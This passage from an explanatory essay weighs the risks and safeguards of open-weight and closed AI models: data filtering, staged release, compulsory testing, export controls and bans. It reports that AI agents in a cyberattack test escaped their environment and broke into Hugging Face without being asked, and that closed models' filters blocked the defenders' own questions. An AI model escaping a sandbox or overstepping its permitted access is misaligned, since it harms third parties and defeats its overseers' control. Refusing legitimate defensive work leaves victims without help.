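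xAI first limited the feature to paying customers and later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It had the power to prevent the abuse from the start and did not use it. Still, when xAI finally changed the service, the change applied to everyone. Nobody can do that for the copies of Stable Diffusion on offenders' computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could build cyberattacks when some of them escaped from the test environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face, though no criminal had asked them to. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. By mid-August, some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it tightened its test environments and began monitoring its models' reasoning more closely, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV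 for AI'* (Kahn, 2026).

Hugging Face used an open model to help analyse the attack because its questions had set off closed models' security filters, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). A filter cannot easily tell a victim from an attacker, because both may ask how the same attack works. AI companies can approve trusted defenders in advance, but a small firm is unlikely to have been approved before it is attacked.

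Keeping the weights secret did not protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents. An open developer could test a model just as carelessly before releasing it, so the break-in is evidence against careless testing more than against closed models in general. It does show that safeguards hinder honest users, and a comparison of open and closed models should account for this.

### Safer ways to publish a model

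Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted long attempts to put the knowledge back and did about as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data. They could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it. Most users would lose very little from this safeguard, though a biologist might find the model less helpful.

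Filtering out hacking knowledge would be harder because the knowledge needed to attack a program is much the same as the knowledge needed to repair it. A model without that knowledge would also be a worse programmer. GLM-5.3 uses the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training.

Filtering has had mixed results for image models. Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in 2022. Some users complained and kept using the earlier version, and offenders could do the same. In 2023 a researcher at Stanford found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images through links in LAION-5B, the open dataset used to train the first versions. LAION withdrew the dataset and later published a cleaned one. An outsider could find the images because LAION had published its data, whereas a company's private dataset might contain similar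 material without anyone outside knowing.

Researchers are also trying to build safeguards that survive changes to the weights, but so far no method withstands every kind of tampering. If a developer relied on one of these safeguards, the risk would be permanent, because the developer couldn't improve the copies people had already downloaded.

A staged release gives defenders access before everyone else. The two weeks allowed for GLM-5.3 is long enough to find and fix some serious flaws, but many organisations take months to install fixes. Waiting two weeks does ordinary users little harm, but waiting a year would do much more, since the model would be out of date by the time they got it and the developer would meanwhile decide who could use its best work.

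### Testing, export controls and bans

Compulsory testing before release, which Amodei favours, could distinguish a model like GLM-5.3 from one like Kimi K3. David Sacks calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and expects it to cause long queues and give China an advantage. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. Users would get some models later, and a developer that couldn't afford the tests might not release its model at all, unless the law exempted weaker models or a public body paid.

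The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of models classed as a "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Other openly licensed models are exempt from some paperwork. The law presumes a systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the European Commission can also designate other models. Computing power alone is a poor guide to risk, since GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 even though they have the same base model.

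Export controls work better on closed models, because a company can still cut off access to them. In June, an American export control order led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. Khawam thinks controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points, but no control can recover weights that a developer has published. Limits on exports of advanced chips would make large models harder to train abroad, but would also leave honest foreign users with fewer or more expensive models.

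A ban would hurt users most. A hospital that keeps patients' records on its own servers would have to send them to a company to use AI, and hosts would no longer compete on price to offer the same model. A gang could still download GLM-5.3 from a server abroad. Hedlin warns that an American ban would also give China the market for open models. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of safety and performance, and to pay only once the models are delivered. He also suggests that closed developers sell the right to distil their models. His plan would preserve the benefits of open weights for users, but taxpayers would pay for it, and foreign developers could still publish dangerous models.

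China could do more than America to stop such releases. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping's July speech praised openness but also called for security and control. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance them. He doubts that it would stop releases out of fear of dissidents, because it already watches its citizens' internet use closely. A cyber threat to Chinese interests might lead it to do so, and then neither honest users nor criminals would get the new models.

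GLM-5.3 will remain available whatever governments decide about future releases. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should concentrate on strengthening computer systems. The café owner cannot secure her payment company's servers herself, but a regulator could require the company to fix serious flaws within days. That would protect her from attackers who use open models, closed models or no AI at all, without restricting people who use open models honestly.
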